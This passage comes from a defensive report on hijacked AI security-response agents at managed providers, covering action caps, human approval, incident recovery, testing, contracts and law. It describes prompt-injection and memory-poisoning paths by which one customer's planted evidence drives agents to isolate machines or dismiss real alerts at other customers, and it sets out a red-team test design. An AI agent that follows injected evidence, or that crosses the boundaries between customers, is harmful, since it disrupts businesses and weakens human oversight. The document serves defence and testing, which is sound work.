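| Wait for a person | Act on a protected system or administrator account, delete files, open a remote shell, lift an isolation or block, share a verdict, act at a fourth customer |

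The middle group contains only actions that the provider can reverse from its console, but they can still be costly for a small business. If the garden centre has two tills, isolating both stops its sales, so the provider also needs to limit these actions within each customer. For a very small customer, it might allow the agent to isolate one computer before asking for approval.

Only a person can lift an isolation, because lifting it could let an intruder back in. If the agent isolates the wrong computer, the customer will have to wait for an analyst to reconnect it, but an analyst should look at such a mistake anyway.

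The gate can also require the agent to check its evidence before it acts. In Barnes's simulated incidents, the four models retrieved trusted evidence about the target before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. GPT-5.2 typically began containment at the fourth of 15 steps and made wrong containments in the most incidents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step and made them in the fewest. Requiring the agent to retrieve the target's own record before isolating it would take seconds and might prevent some of these errors, even when nobody has attacked the agent.

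Letting an agent close alerts freely is risky, even though closing an alert changes nothing on the customer's systems, because the agent may dismiss real attacks. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) reports that language models sorting alerts in a simulated company removed 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the real attacks they processed.

Canale then put a fixed policy in front of the model, Gemini 4. Alerts with a high risk score went straight to analysts, and the model could close the rest only when it was very confident. As a result, 80% of the detected attacks reached analysts whatever the model concluded. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it in the first three simulations, but it dismissed four in three new simulations. A provider could divide alerts the same way and count closures as well as isolations. If alerts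 from a hundred customers all close for the same reason within an hour, an analyst should review them.

### Whether waiting helps real attackers

The main drawback of a cap is delay, and intruders move quickly. CrowdStrike (2026) found that criminals' average breakout time, the period between first access and moving to another system, fell to 29 minutes in 2025. The fastest breakout took 27 seconds, and in one intrusion data theft began within four minutes. CrowdStrike uses the 29-minute figure to promote its agentic service, so it has an interest in stressing speed.

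A cap on how many customers an agent can reach does not delay its response at the first three. If the agent needs 89 seconds, it can isolate the clerk's computer well before an average intruder moves to another machine, provided the alert comes early enough. If the intruder moves in 27 seconds, the agent would be too late even without a cap.

Breakout time is also measured within a single organisation. An intruder who moves from one computer to another at the garden centre doesn't get any closer to the clinic. If he has broken into the clinic too, the clinic's own alert starts a separate count, and its agent can respond immediately. The cap mostly delays action at customers that have no alert of their own. These customers have less to lose from waiting, and they are the ones a hijacked agent would harm without good reason.

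The delay matters most when criminals hit many customers at once through a shared tool, as in the Kaseya attack. The provider-wide limit could then hold back real responses while files are being encrypted. An analyst must be able to raise the limit quickly for one named action, such as stopping a particular program. The decision itself need not take long. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) found that people took a median of 33 seconds to judge a request when the approval screen explained its full consequences. Most of the delay would come from waiting for someone to look at the screen, so the limit only works well if an analyst is on duty at all hours.

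### When reviewers approve everything

Approval is a weak safeguard if analysts click "yes" out of habit. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding task and replaced one routine approval request with one for a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and the testers caught six of the 116 it missed.

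Anthropic was using these results to justify replacing approval requests with its automated check. The testers were also working in a test environment where a mistake would have no consequences for them. Security analysts with real customers might be more careful, but they also see far more than 50 alerts.

Asking people to set rules in advance doesn't help if the rules send every decision back to them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent. One group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each type of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked less of the agent's unrequested activity than people who approved every action separately. Participants approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead. A provider should therefore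 settle as many cases as it can with firm rules, and save its analysts' attention for the few that remain.

Showing approvers more context also helps them refuse unsafe actions. Hossain and colleagues asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's actions, some of which looked harmless alone but, combined with earlier steps, did something the user had forbidden. Participants allowed 55.0% of the unsafe actions when they saw an ordinary approval request, and 24.2% when the screen showed the original instructions and the combined effect of the agent's earlier steps. Isolating one laptop at each of 400 customers poses a similar problem, because each isolation can look harmless alone.

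Most of this improvement came from the additional facts. A plain chronological log with the same information brought the rate down to 32.5%, and the study was too small to show that the summary was better than the log. At a security provider, the screen could show that the agent has already isolated computers at three customers, that all three actions are based on one log entry from the garden centre, and that the fourth customer has no alert of its own. The gate's records should supply these facts, because a hijacked agent could write a misleading summary.

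Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe actions, so one approval shouldn't remove the cap. The provider could let the first approval extend an action to ten more customers, the second to 50, and the third to the rest, with a different analyst deciding each time. Before each approval, the analyst would see what had happened to the previous group. Detection rules are released in similar stages. In a real emergency, three approvals could still cover all 400 customers within minutes. Staged approval also gives analysts a few large decisions instead of hundreds of small ones, which may make them more careful. Anthropic found that its users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of the plans that its coding agent presented.

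## Stopping and repairing damage across customers

A cap limits how far a hijacked agent gets, but someone at the provider still has to notice the problem, stop the agent and undo what it did. No provider appears to have described doing this after a response agent harmed customers it should not have acted on. The procedure below therefore combines official guidance for service providers, general advice on AI incidents, and the manuals of security products.

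### Signs that harm has crossed between customers

A single wrong action by an agent may not look suspicious, but the pattern of its actions across customers reveals more. In *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, published in May 2026, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and agencies in four other countries warn that a tricked agent acts under its own trusted identity, so the audit logs look legitimate and staff take longer to notice.

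| Sign | How a hijack could cause it | How a real attack could cause it |
|---|---|---|
| The same unusual action at several customers within minutes | Agents are acting on one false claim | A criminal is using the same tools against all of them |
| An action at a customer whose own records hold no evidence for it | The evidence came from another customer, where an attacker forged it | The provider is blocking a criminal's server before he reaches this customer |
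| A burst of changes after one shared verdict | The verdict is false, and many customers use the program or address it names | The verdict is right, and the threat has already spread |

Real attacks that produce these signs may be getting more common. *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026) reports a US government alert of 30 November about attack tools run by AI agents. The tools use familiar techniques but let criminals target more organisations, faster. A provider that treated every burst as a hijack would switch off its defences when many customers needed them.

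An analyst can often tell a real campaign from a false verdict by opening the records of three or four affected customers. In a real campaign, some of the records should show actual harm, such as someone using a stolen password. After a false verdict, they may show only the program or address that the verdict names, which the customers may have used daily for months. This check can mislead, because the provider may have acted before a real attacker did any harm, or a hijacker may have forged evidence at several customers.

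Customers may notice the damage before the provider does. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a guide by the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA to incidents with advanced AI agents, recommends a way for affected outsiders to report problems. At a security provider, a call about an unexplained isolation should go straight to the incident team, because an ordinary help desk might log three such calls as three separate faults.

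### Choosing what to stop

Switching the agents off ends their part in the harm, but it may leave every customer poorly defended. The provider has two narrower options.

| What the provider stops | What still works | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the agents do | Fixed detection rules and human analysts | Real alerts pile up unread |
| Agents' actions at all customers | Agents read telemetry and suggest responses | Real attackers gain time while actions wait for an analyst |
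| Agents' actions at selected customers | Full service for everyone else | Harm continues at any customer the provider has overlooked |

At Sophos, for example, AI closes 52% of cases alone. A full stop would leave analysts with 100 cases for every 48 they see now and no agents to help investigate them, and a small night shift could not keep up.

A stop on actions keeps most of that help. It has to cover closing alerts, sharing verdicts and writing to shared memory, as well as isolating computers. It should also cover ordinary software that acts on the suspect verdict. Existing isolations and blocks stay in place, so a customer under real attack keeps the protection it already has. But new responses take longer. An analyst who needs 15 minutes to approve an isolation is still faster than the average intruder, who takes 29 minutes to move to a second system, but slower than the fastest intruders.

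Stopping the agents only at selected customers is the least disruptive option, provided responders can trace how the harm spread from the records. Japan's AI safety institute (Japan AISI) warns that failing to grasp the scope of an incident can lead to an excessive suspension of the whole system. A sensible default is to stop the agents' actions at all customers first, then restore them wherever the records rule out a connection. Shutting the agents down entirely makes more sense if the attacker may control their software, because the agents' reports would then be unreliable too.

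Saul (2026), who runs the incident response team for AWS customers, advises organisations to prepare a decision tree before an incident, covering what they can isolate without breaking production and what harm doing nothing could cause. A security provider's tree should also name someone on each shift who may order the agent stopped. Otherwise, a hijacked agent without a cap could reach dozens more customers while an analyst looked for a manager to approve the order.

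### The order of work

1. Freeze all pending and new actions.
2. Revoke every agent credential that can change a customer's systems.
3. Copy what the agents read and did to storage they cannot reach.
4. Find the first customer, whose data started the chain.
5. Withdraw the verdicts, rules and memories that came from that data.
6. Reverse the wrong actions.
7. Check the results against records that the agents could not change.

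NIST, NSA and CISA list evidence collection before shutdown, though they put both in the same stage of the response. Their advice covers only incidents in which nobody instructed the agent, which excludes prompt injection, so it applies to a hijack only by analogy. In a hijack, freezing the agents should come before collecting evidence because the harm can spread within seconds. Freezing them doesn't have to destroy evidence, since their prompts and memories can stay where they are.

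Revoking credentials also stops calls that bypass the action gate. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, recommends also blocking the agent's outbound connections. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recommends making shared storage read-only and switching off automatic synchronisation, which helps even before anyone knows how the attack works. At a security provider, these steps would keep a false verdict from reaching more customers while staff investigate.

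The provider has to give agents separate read-only credentials beforehand, or revoking their access will end the monitoring too. It also has to set up separate accounts for staff to make repairs, because otherwise they will be unable to release computers once the agents lose access.

### Tracing the harm to its source

Google Cloud tells users to remove a compromised agent identity by deleting the instance the agent runs in, and to back up the logs of affected resources. The backup should come first, because deletion may destroy the agent's working state. The one-customer procedure requires providers to clear each run's context when a case ends, but they must first save the prompt, tool calls and retrieved documents. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre warns that without such records, it can be hard to prove how someone manipulated the system.

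The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, points out that an attack may pass through several agents, searches and tool calls before its purpose becomes visible. Investigators can use the same references that let a provider withdraw a false verdict to trace the clinic's isolation back to the log entry at the garden centre. If a second affected customer's records lead to the same entry, investigators have probably found the source. If they lead somewhere else, the attacker may have planted evidence in two places.

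These records contain customers' confidential data, so the Alliance recommends strict access controls and limited retention. However, the NCSC and its partners advise keeping the most important logs for at least six months, because incidents can go unnoticed for that long. A shared memory may stay in use for years, so the provider should keep the record of its origin for as long as it keeps the memory. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also advise that agents have no write access to logs and that a person review any request to delete them.

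### Clearing the agents' memory

Replacing the model doesn't remove a false memory, because the new model reads the same store. *Zombie Agents* (2026) found that shortening or summarising the memory doesn't reliably remove planted instructions either. In *MemoryGraft* (2025), the attacker planted false examples of past successes, which kept steering the agent until someone cleaned or rebuilt the store.

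Cleaning an agent's memory is much easier if the provider knows where each entry came from. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes recording each entry's source, version and time when the agent writes it, so that the memory can be rolled back later. If software outside the model also adds the customer's name, staff can search for all entries drawn from the garden centre's data, including any the provider has since copied from a private memory to a shared one.

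If the entries have no such labels, the provider can restore the whole store from a copy made before the attack. This also discards every legitimate lesson added since the copy was made, and it requires a copy that the agents could not alter.

### What the provider can undo

| Action | How to undo it | What the customer may still lose |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated computer | Send a release command | Work and sales while it was offline |
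| Disabled account | Enable it again | The user's working time |
| Blocked address | Remove the block | Use of the service in the meantime |
| Deleted file | Restore a backup, if there is one | Changes since the last backup |
| Wrongly closed alert | Reopen the case | The time an intruder had to work unseen |

A shop cannot recover a lost Saturday's trading, so the provider should release computers in order of business impact. For example, a clinic's booking server should come before a spare laptop.

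The provider should also check each action before reversing it, because some may have been right. The garden centre does have an intruder, and releasing its computer from isolation would help him. Staff also can't rely on one console list to find every isolated machine. Sophos' *Admin Isolated Devices* notes that its list leaves out computers that isolated themselves because their health status turned red, and a false verdict might also turn it red.

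Large reversals take time even when everything works. Microsoft limits release commands sent by other software to 100 a minute and 1,500 an hour. A retailer with 4,000 wrongly isolated tills would wait more than two hours for the last one to be released.

### When the release command cannot arrive

An isolated computer normally keeps only its connection to the security product's cloud service, and it receives the release command through that connection. But if the computer sends all its traffic through a virtual private network (VPN), isolation can cut both the VPN and this connection. Microsoft therefore recommends routing the security product's traffic outside the VPN.

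*Defender for Endpoint Agent Stuck in Isolation*, a guide from the managed security provider Red Canary for its customers, explains how to release an isolated computer manually. Staff first restart the computer. If that fails on a Windows machine, they download a release script from the console, carry it to the computer and run it there as an administrator. Each script works on only one computer, so releasing 40 laptops this way requires 40 scripts and someone at each laptop.

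An isolated computer may be hard to reconnect. In *Remove a wiped device from Defender For Endpoint isolation*, an administrator posting as The_Red_Telletubby (2024) described a computer that staff could not rebuild over the network because it was isolated. The release script apparently failed, and the computer still seemed isolated after they wiped it. This is one user's account, but it is a good reason to test the release procedure on a few machines before an incident.

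Two settings can reduce the problem. Microsoft offers selective isolation, which keeps chosen repair tools connected, but an intruder might use the same connections. Kaspersky's *Canceling network isolation of a Windows device* (2024) describes a setting that ends isolation after a set period unless someone ends it sooner. The time limit reconnects a computer that no command can reach, but it also reconnects one that an intruder still controls if analysts have not finished in time.

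### Checking the repair and restarting

If a provider uses another agent to confirm that everything has been repaired, that agent may miss some of the damage. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 leading models the disks and security alerts of ten compromised computers. No model found and fixed everything on even one of them. The models dealt well with problems that the alerts pointed to but struggled to find intrusions that had raised no alert.

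People should compare the agents' reports with records the agents could not write to, such as the customer's own login history and firewall settings. It is also worth phoning the customer to ask whether the tills work.

Before letting the agents act again, staff can replay the saved attack with dummy tools that record each request without carrying it out. They need many replays because the same input can produce different actions. Even after 50 replays without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 7%, so the provider should restore the agents' powers at a few customers first.

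### Telling customers

Affected customers need a full account of what the agent did on their systems. The first customer needs a separate call, since it also has to deal with an intruder who may be reading its email. Customers that received the false verdict without visible harm should check whether anything stopped working. The provider should also notify the maker of a wrongly blocked program, even if they have no contract.

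The NCSC and its partners say contracts should set out how and when a provider tells customers about an incident, and should cover both suspected and confirmed incidents on the provider's own infrastructure. A hijacked agent ought to count as such an incident, even if nobody broke into the provider's systems. The law may set separate deadlines for reports to the authorities.

During the Kaseya attack, Rapid7 (2021) sent an advisory to all its managed detection and response customers after the first alerts on 2 July. It told them how to disable Kaseya's software, searched their systems for signs of the attack and notified those affected. Rapid7 had little reason to hesitate because it had no part in causing the incident, whereas a provider whose own agent did the damage has more to lose by warning customers early.

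By 8 July, criminals were also emailing Kaseya victims fake software fixes that installed an attack tool. A provider's warning should therefore contain no links or attachments, and customers should be able to confirm it by calling a number they already have.

The warning can protect the garden centre, the first victim, by leaving out its name, industry and town, along with any computer or user names from its logs. Other customers need only the time of the false verdict, the program it named, the actions to look for and a number to call.

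### How customers can cut the provider off

A customer may not want to wait for the provider to stop the damage. The NCSC and its partners advise customers to route all traffic to and from the provider through one dedicated VPN or similar connection, which would give them a single link to cut. But security software often connects directly to its maker's cloud service, so a customer may also have to disable the provider's accounts and withdraw its permissions in that service. The agencies warn that customers often overlook old provider accounts when a contract ends. A customer needs a current list of provider accounts, and a paper copy of the response plan in case the network is down.

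Cutting every connection to the provider also ends its monitoring, and can leave a computer isolated if the provider can no longer send the command to release it. A customer of a service like Sophos's could instead change its setting from Authorize to Collaborate, so that the provider keeps watching but needs permission to act. The customer should cut every connection only if the provider has lost control of its own systems or doesn't answer the phone.

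### An invented Saturday

Suppose the example provider has 400 customers. It ties each agent run to one customer, but it shares verdicts on programs after a single finding and has no cap. The attacker at the garden centre picks an appointment program that 13 other customers use, including the clinic.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:50 | The attacker makes the program look like malware. The garden centre's agent isolates the computer and labels the program malicious. |
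| 08:54 | The provider shares the verdict. By 09:00, agents have isolated 61 computers at the 13 other customers. |
| 09:03 | The clinic phones to say that its booking server is offline. |
| 09:10 | An analyst checks three affected customers, including the clinic. All have used the program for months, and none shows any other sign of an attack. |
| 09:14 | The shift leader stops agents' actions at all 400 customers and leaves monitoring on. |
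| 09:20 | Staff revoke the agents' powers to make changes and copy their records. |
| 09:35 | The records lead to the garden centre. Staff withdraw the verdict. |
| 09:40 | Staff start phoning the garden centre and the 13 affected customers, and send the other 386 a short warning. |
| 09:45 | An agent reports a stolen password in use at a builder's merchant. An analyst disables the account 11 minutes later. |
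| 09:50 | Staff release the clinic's server and four other computers, then the rest in groups. |
| 10:20 | 58 of the 61 computers are back. Three laptops don't respond. |
| 13:00 | A technician runs the release script on the last laptop. |
| Monday | Staff compare closed cases with customers' login records. They find that a shared memory, also drawn from the garden centre, led agents to dismiss two alerts. One was a real intrusion. |
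| Wednesday | After repeated replays, the agents may act again at ten customers. |

The stop at 09:14 prevented further actions on the false verdict, but it came too late to prevent any of the 61 isolations, just as Kaseya's shutdown came too late for the providers already hit. Staff could have released the clinic's server by 09:20, saving the clinic half an hour, because an analyst had already checked its records and the freeze would have kept the automation from isolating it again.

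The builder's merchant was harmed because the stop was so broad. It didn't use the appointment program, and by 09:35 the provider knew which customers did. If staff had then restored the agents' powers at the unconnected customers, an agent might have disabled the stolen account in about 89 seconds. But staff had not yet searched the shared memory, so they could not be sure which customers were unconnected. Searching it at 09:35 for entries from the garden centre would have shown them, and would also have exposed the dismissed intrusion two days earlier.

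## Checking a provider before and during a contract

In the Saturday example, one false finding at the garden centre led agents to isolate computers at 13 other customers. The provider could have found this weakness before an attacker did by running a test with two invented customers, without closing any real business. A customer, auditor or insurer can ask for such a test, and the contract can then limit the risks that testing can't rule out.

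### A test with two dummy customers

The tester plants material at one dummy customer, the source, and watches another, the target, where nothing should happen.

1. The provider sets up both dummies like real customers, with the same sensors, permissions and automation.
2. The tester records the target's blocks, detection rules, accounts and open alerts.
3. The tester plants text or evidence in the source's telemetry. Each item carries a unique code and aims at something harmless, such as isolating an empty virtual machine at the target.
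4. The provider's real agent investigates, using the real log pipeline. A laboratory copy won't do, because its prompt, tools or log processing may differ.
5. The tester looks for the code in the record of what the agent read. If it isn't there, the trial doesn't count.
6. The tester compares the target with its earlier state and searches for the code in everything the customers share.

Each path between customers needs its own trials.

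| Path | What the tester plants at the source | What would count as a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| Shared credential | A claim that a machine at the target is part of the incident | Any action on that machine |
| Mixed context | A claim that all current alerts belong to an authorised test | A closed alert at the target |
| Shared verdict | A harmless program that behaves like malware and contacts a test address | A block on that address at the target |
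| Learned rule | Signs that a made-up backup tool is always safe | A later alert about that tool, wrongly closed at the target |
| Handoff | A false finding that the agent may copy into its report | A command at the target from a coordinating agent or remote management tool |

The provider has to agree to the test, because secretly planting false evidence in a live service could harm real customers and might break the law. Even with permission, a false verdict could spread beyond the two dummy customers, so the tester should use an address they own and programs that no real customer has. Afterwards the provider has to remove every verdict and memory the test created, which also shows whether it can.

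A badly prepared test can miss a real problem. If the provider ignores evidence from trial accounts, as it probably should, and treats the source as a trial account, no verdict will spread. If it requires evidence from two customers before it blocks an address, the tester needs a second source. The tester should also check that the test can detect a verdict passing from one customer to another. An analyst could share a genuine verdict about the test address. If the tester doesn't see it arrive at the target, he would have missed a false one too.

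### Testing as if the hijack had succeeded

If a model resists planted text well, a test can miss poor separation between customers. Suppose the text hijacks the agent in six of 300 trials, and none of those hijacks reaches the target in another customer's environment. That result is still compatible with a hijacked agent crossing between customers up to 39% of the time. The provider's next model might be easier to hijack, and the poor separation would still be there.

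The tester can avoid this by replacing the model with a script that behaves like a fully hijacked agent. The script starts inside a normal run for the source, uses that run's real credential and tools, and tries to act on the target. It names the target directly, uses the target's device numbers, looks for other credentials in the agent's settings, and writes a false verdict to any shared list it can reach. Baig and colleagues also assume a fully hijacked agent in their formula.

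The provider fails if even one action succeeds at the target. If the provider's software refuses every request, that result doesn't depend on how well the model resists attacks, but the script can only try routes the tester thought of. The script needs no model, so a provider could run it automatically before every software release.

The trials with the real agent are still needed alongside the script, because an agent may reach a false verdict from misleading evidence without making a forbidden request. Only the full test would show what happens next.

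### What zero crossings means

If the true crossing rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no crossings in *n* independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that still has a 5% chance of producing a clean result is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

This is the "rule of three". The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. After 300 trials without a crossing, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. (The figure of about 7% for 50 replays given earlier is slightly higher than 3/50 because it allows a 2.5% chance of error instead of 5%.)

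A rate just below 1% is not very reassuring. An attacker who made 20 independent attempts at that rate would have an 18% chance of at least one crossing, and a single crossing might affect hundreds of customers. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 trials.

The result also applies only to the attacks tried. A tester who writes 30 attacks and runs each ten times has 300 trials, but if an attack's wording largely determines whether it works, the repeats add little. The evidence is then closer to that from 30 trials, which gives a bound of about 10%. An attacker who adapts his wording to each refusal may find an attack unlike any of the 30.

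Trials on one path provide no evidence about the others. If the tester divides 300 trials equally among the five paths, each gets 60, and the bound for each is 5%.

The tester should set the number of trials in advance and report all of them. Otherwise, a provider could repeat a short test until a run showed no crossings. If there is a crossing, the provider should fix the cause and restart the count.

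### When to repeat the test

A clean result applies only to the service as it was on the day of the test. The provider should repeat the full test when it changes the model, the agent's instructions or tools, the login scheme, or anything customers share. Suppliers also make changes, so the provider needs to know when the model's maker replaces a version.

At Sophos's pace of 89 seconds per automated response, 300 trials run one after another would take about seven and a half hours. Testing the learned-rule path takes longer because a false memory may not surface for weeks. The tester could watch for this by keeping both dummies running throughout the contract.

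*American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, recommends that organisations using AI agents build "defensible records of risk mitigation". Dated test records that include failures and repairs would be more convincing for this purpose than a policy document.

### Questions to ask the provider

Many customers are too small to commission a test, but any customer can ask five questions and insist on evidence.

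| Question | Evidence that answers it | A poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the customer identifier for each agent run? | The tool definitions, and a demonstration in which the software refuses a call for another customer | "We tell the model to stay with one customer" |
| What do customers share? | A list of shared logins, verdicts, rules and memories, with one entry traced to its source | "Your data never leaves your tenant" |
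| Which actions run without a person? | The action gate's current settings, and last month's count of each action, including closed alerts and reversals | "Humans stay in control" |
| Who can stop the agents? | The rota for nights and weekends, showing who has the authority | "Our operations team" |
| How fast can they do it? | A timed drill, from the order to the last action | A target in a brochure |

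The poor answers may all be true. Swimlane's product, for example, keeps case details in each customer's tenant but still shares verdicts.

The time a provider needs to stop its agents is more informative when converted into the number of customers at risk. At five seconds per action, an agent with a shared login and no cap could reach 12 customers a minute, so a provider that needs ten minutes to stop it puts up to 120 customers at risk.

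A provider's general security certificate may not cover its AI agents. The auditor may have checked staff passwords, backups and office access without examining what a response agent's login can reach. The customer should ask whether the audit covered the agents, and whether it took place before the provider introduced them.

### Terms to put in the contract

**Unattended action.** The contract should state what agents may do without approval, how many of the customer's computers they may isolate, and which systems they may never act on by themselves. For the clinic, that system is the booking server. The contract should also require the provider to give notice before it allows agents to do more on their own.

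**Sharing.** A customer can opt out of contributing its findings, or of letting other customers' findings trigger automatic action on its systems. If the clinic only stops contributing, it keeps more information private but can still be harmed by a false verdict drawn from the garden centre's data. To protect its systems, it has to block the automatic action. It could still receive other customers' findings as warnings for an analyst to check.

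**Separation and logs.** In their 2022 joint advisory on managed service providers (AA22-131A), the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the NCSC and their partners tell customers to make sure the contract forbids the provider from reusing administrator credentials across customers. On a plain reading, one agent login with administrator powers at 400 customers breaks that rule. The agencies also say that a customer who relies on a provider for logging should be able to see the provider's presence, activities and connections on its network. For a response agent, the logs should include each tool call and the evidence behind it. When that evidence came from another customer, the provider can supply a reference number that an independent auditor can trace.

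**Notice.** The contract should require the provider to phone the customer within a set number of hours of suspecting that an agent acted wrongly because of another customer's data. This requirement should also cover attempts that an action gate blocked.

The advisory recommends stating who is responsible for hardening, detection and incident response, and warns customers to consider the provider's subcontractors. Resold services need particular care. If a dental practice has a contract only with its local IT company, which buys monitoring from a larger security provider, the practice may have no direct right to see the security provider's logs or stop its agents unless the IT company has obtained those rights for it.

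The contract should say that an action taken on false data from another customer counts as the provider's failure, even if every login worked correctly. Otherwise, the provider may argue that the harmed customer authorised automatic responses. The provider is probably the only party that could compensate the harmed customer, because the attacker is unlikely to pay and the harmed customer probably has no contract with the customer where the attack began, and may never learn its name.

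### When many customers claim at once

Service contracts often limit what a provider owes each customer, for example to one year's fees. If the clinic pays the example provider £30,000 a year under such a cap, and a wrongful isolation costs the clinic £200,000, it can recover at most £30,000.

The clinic may not recover even that sum if the same incident harms all 400 customers. Their capped claims would total £12 million, equal to the provider's annual fees from them. An insurance policy usually has an aggregate limit, the most it will pay in one policy period. If the provider's limit is £5 million and it has little other money, each customer would receive about £12,500, or less if legal costs also come out of the limit. A higher cap therefore helps the clinic only if the provider can pay the claims.

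Insurers have difficulty covering these losses because they are linked. Suppose each of a provider's 400 customers has a 1% chance per year of making a £30,000 claim. The provider can expect four claims a year, or £120,000. If the claims are independent, there is only about a 0.3% chance of more than ten in a year. Now suppose instead that a single hijack would harm all 400 customers, and has a 1% chance of happening each year. The average annual cost is still £120,000, but most years have no claims and a rare year has £12 million. A premium based on past claims would look adequate until that year.

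The same insurer may also cover the clinic, the law firm and dozens of the provider's other customers for lost business. It would then face claims from all of them at once, and could recover little from a provider that was running out of money.

Many insurance policies treat all claims from one cause as a single claim, so they share one limit. A provider may also have separate policies for cyberattacks and professional mistakes, and a hijacked agent involves both. The provider should ask its insurers in writing which policy would cover such an incident, and customers should ask to see the reply and the aggregate limit.

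The technical controls reduce this financial risk. If a tested limit confines the damage to three customers, their capped claims total £90,000, which an ordinary policy can pay. An insurer could reasonably make such a limit, and regular tests of it, a condition of cover.

### What official guidance and law require

Only one of the four most relevant official texts, the EU's NIS2 directive, was binding on managed security providers in early December 2026. None of the four specifically covers AI agents that spread harm from one customer to another.

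The 2022 advisory comes closest in substance. It advises providers to keep each customer's data separate, and their services where applicable, to limit the damage from a single attack. Customers can enforce this advice only by putting it in a contract. The advisory also predates response agents and does not cover verdicts or memories shared between customers.

The NSA (2026) published the agencies' newer advice, *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, on 30 April, and partner agencies published it the next day. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes it as the first cybersecurity guidance on AI agents from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. According to A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASDs ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* (2026), the guidance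 is for anyone who builds or runs such agents and recommends starting with lower-risk tasks. A security provider could do this by having agents only investigate for some months before allowing them to isolate anything. NCSC-NZ's *Careful adoption of Agentic AI Services* says the guidance also covers risks from integrations and "downstream use", which is broad enough to include a provider's customers.

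NIS2 applies to medium and large managed security providers through national laws that EU countries had to pass by October 2024. Several were late, so customers need to check the law in their own country. The directive requires providers to take appropriate measures to manage security risks, including those from suppliers. After a significant incident, the provider must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month. Where appropriate, it must also tell customers whose service is likely to suffer, without undue delay.

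An incident can be significant under NIS2 because it causes considerable damage to other people or organisations. Wrongly isolating the clinic's booking server could therefore be reportable even if the provider's own systems kept running. But the directive doesn't specifically require providers to keep one customer's data from triggering action at another.

The UK still applies its 2018 regulations, which implemented the directive that NIS2 replaced, as Heywood explains in *UK to update cyber security regime with Cyber Security and Resilience Bill*. Those regulations don't cover managed service providers. A bill still before Parliament would change that. The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November, and the Lords are due to take up the bill again on 7 December, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026).

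As introduced, UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) covers companies that manage a customer's IT under contract and connect to its systems, and it names monitoring as one form of management. That includes most managed security providers that serve UK customers, even those based abroad. They would have to manage risks to the systems they rely on and limit the impact of incidents. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the committee examining the bill that providers must consider attackers' use of AI, according to Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Fourth sitting)* (2026).

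Under the bill, whether a provider must report an incident depends partly on how many users were affected and any impact on their systems. However, the incident must also have affected the operation or security of the systems behind the service. A hijacked agent fits that description fairly well, but a provider might dispute that a false shared verdict does, because every system worked as designed.

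The bill's deadlines are long compared with how fast an agent can act. The provider has 24 hours to send the regulator a first notice and 72 hours to send a full one. It doesn't have to identify the UK customers likely to suffer until after the full notice, and must then tell them "as soon as reasonably practicable". In the Saturday example, the last laptop was back by 13:00 the same day, but a provider that used all the time allowed could wait until Tuesday to start working out whom to tell. A contract that requires the provider to call the customer within hours is much more useful.

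Most small providers would be exempt from these duties, because the bill excludes firms below medium size unless a regulator designates them as critical suppliers. Narayan said the bill would cover about 11% of managed service providers but 97.6% of the sector's revenue. The exempt firms include many of the local providers that serve garden centres and dental practices. The Kaseya attackers reached their victims largely through small providers.

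Members of Parliament discussed the concentration of customers at single providers. One told the committee that the real risk lay in "the level of privileged access and cross-customer dependency", not in size alone, and Narayan agreed. Another proposal, Amendment 10, would have stopped a provider from taking on so many customers in one sector that an incident could seriously disrupt the economy or daily life. The opposition's spokesman worried that it would restrict customers' choice and access to scarce expertise, and the committee approved the clause without it. A limit on customer numbers would also have been a crude way to control this risk, since 400 customers with separate credentials may be safer than 40 who share one login.

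Howse (2026) reports in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that the government has since amended the bill to widen the data providers must consider when deciding whether to report. A further amendment, tabled on 19 October, is meant to help the government learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Regulations and consultation will follow, and they could be a chance to ask for explicit rules on separating customers.

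Customers will have to wait for the bill's protection even after it passes. Mayer Brown (2025) expected the detailed rules on risk management and incident notices to come through secondary legislation. ComplianceHub.Wiki, an unofficial site, expects the main duties to take effect around 2028. A customer who signs a three-year contract now would have only the contract to rely on for much of its term.
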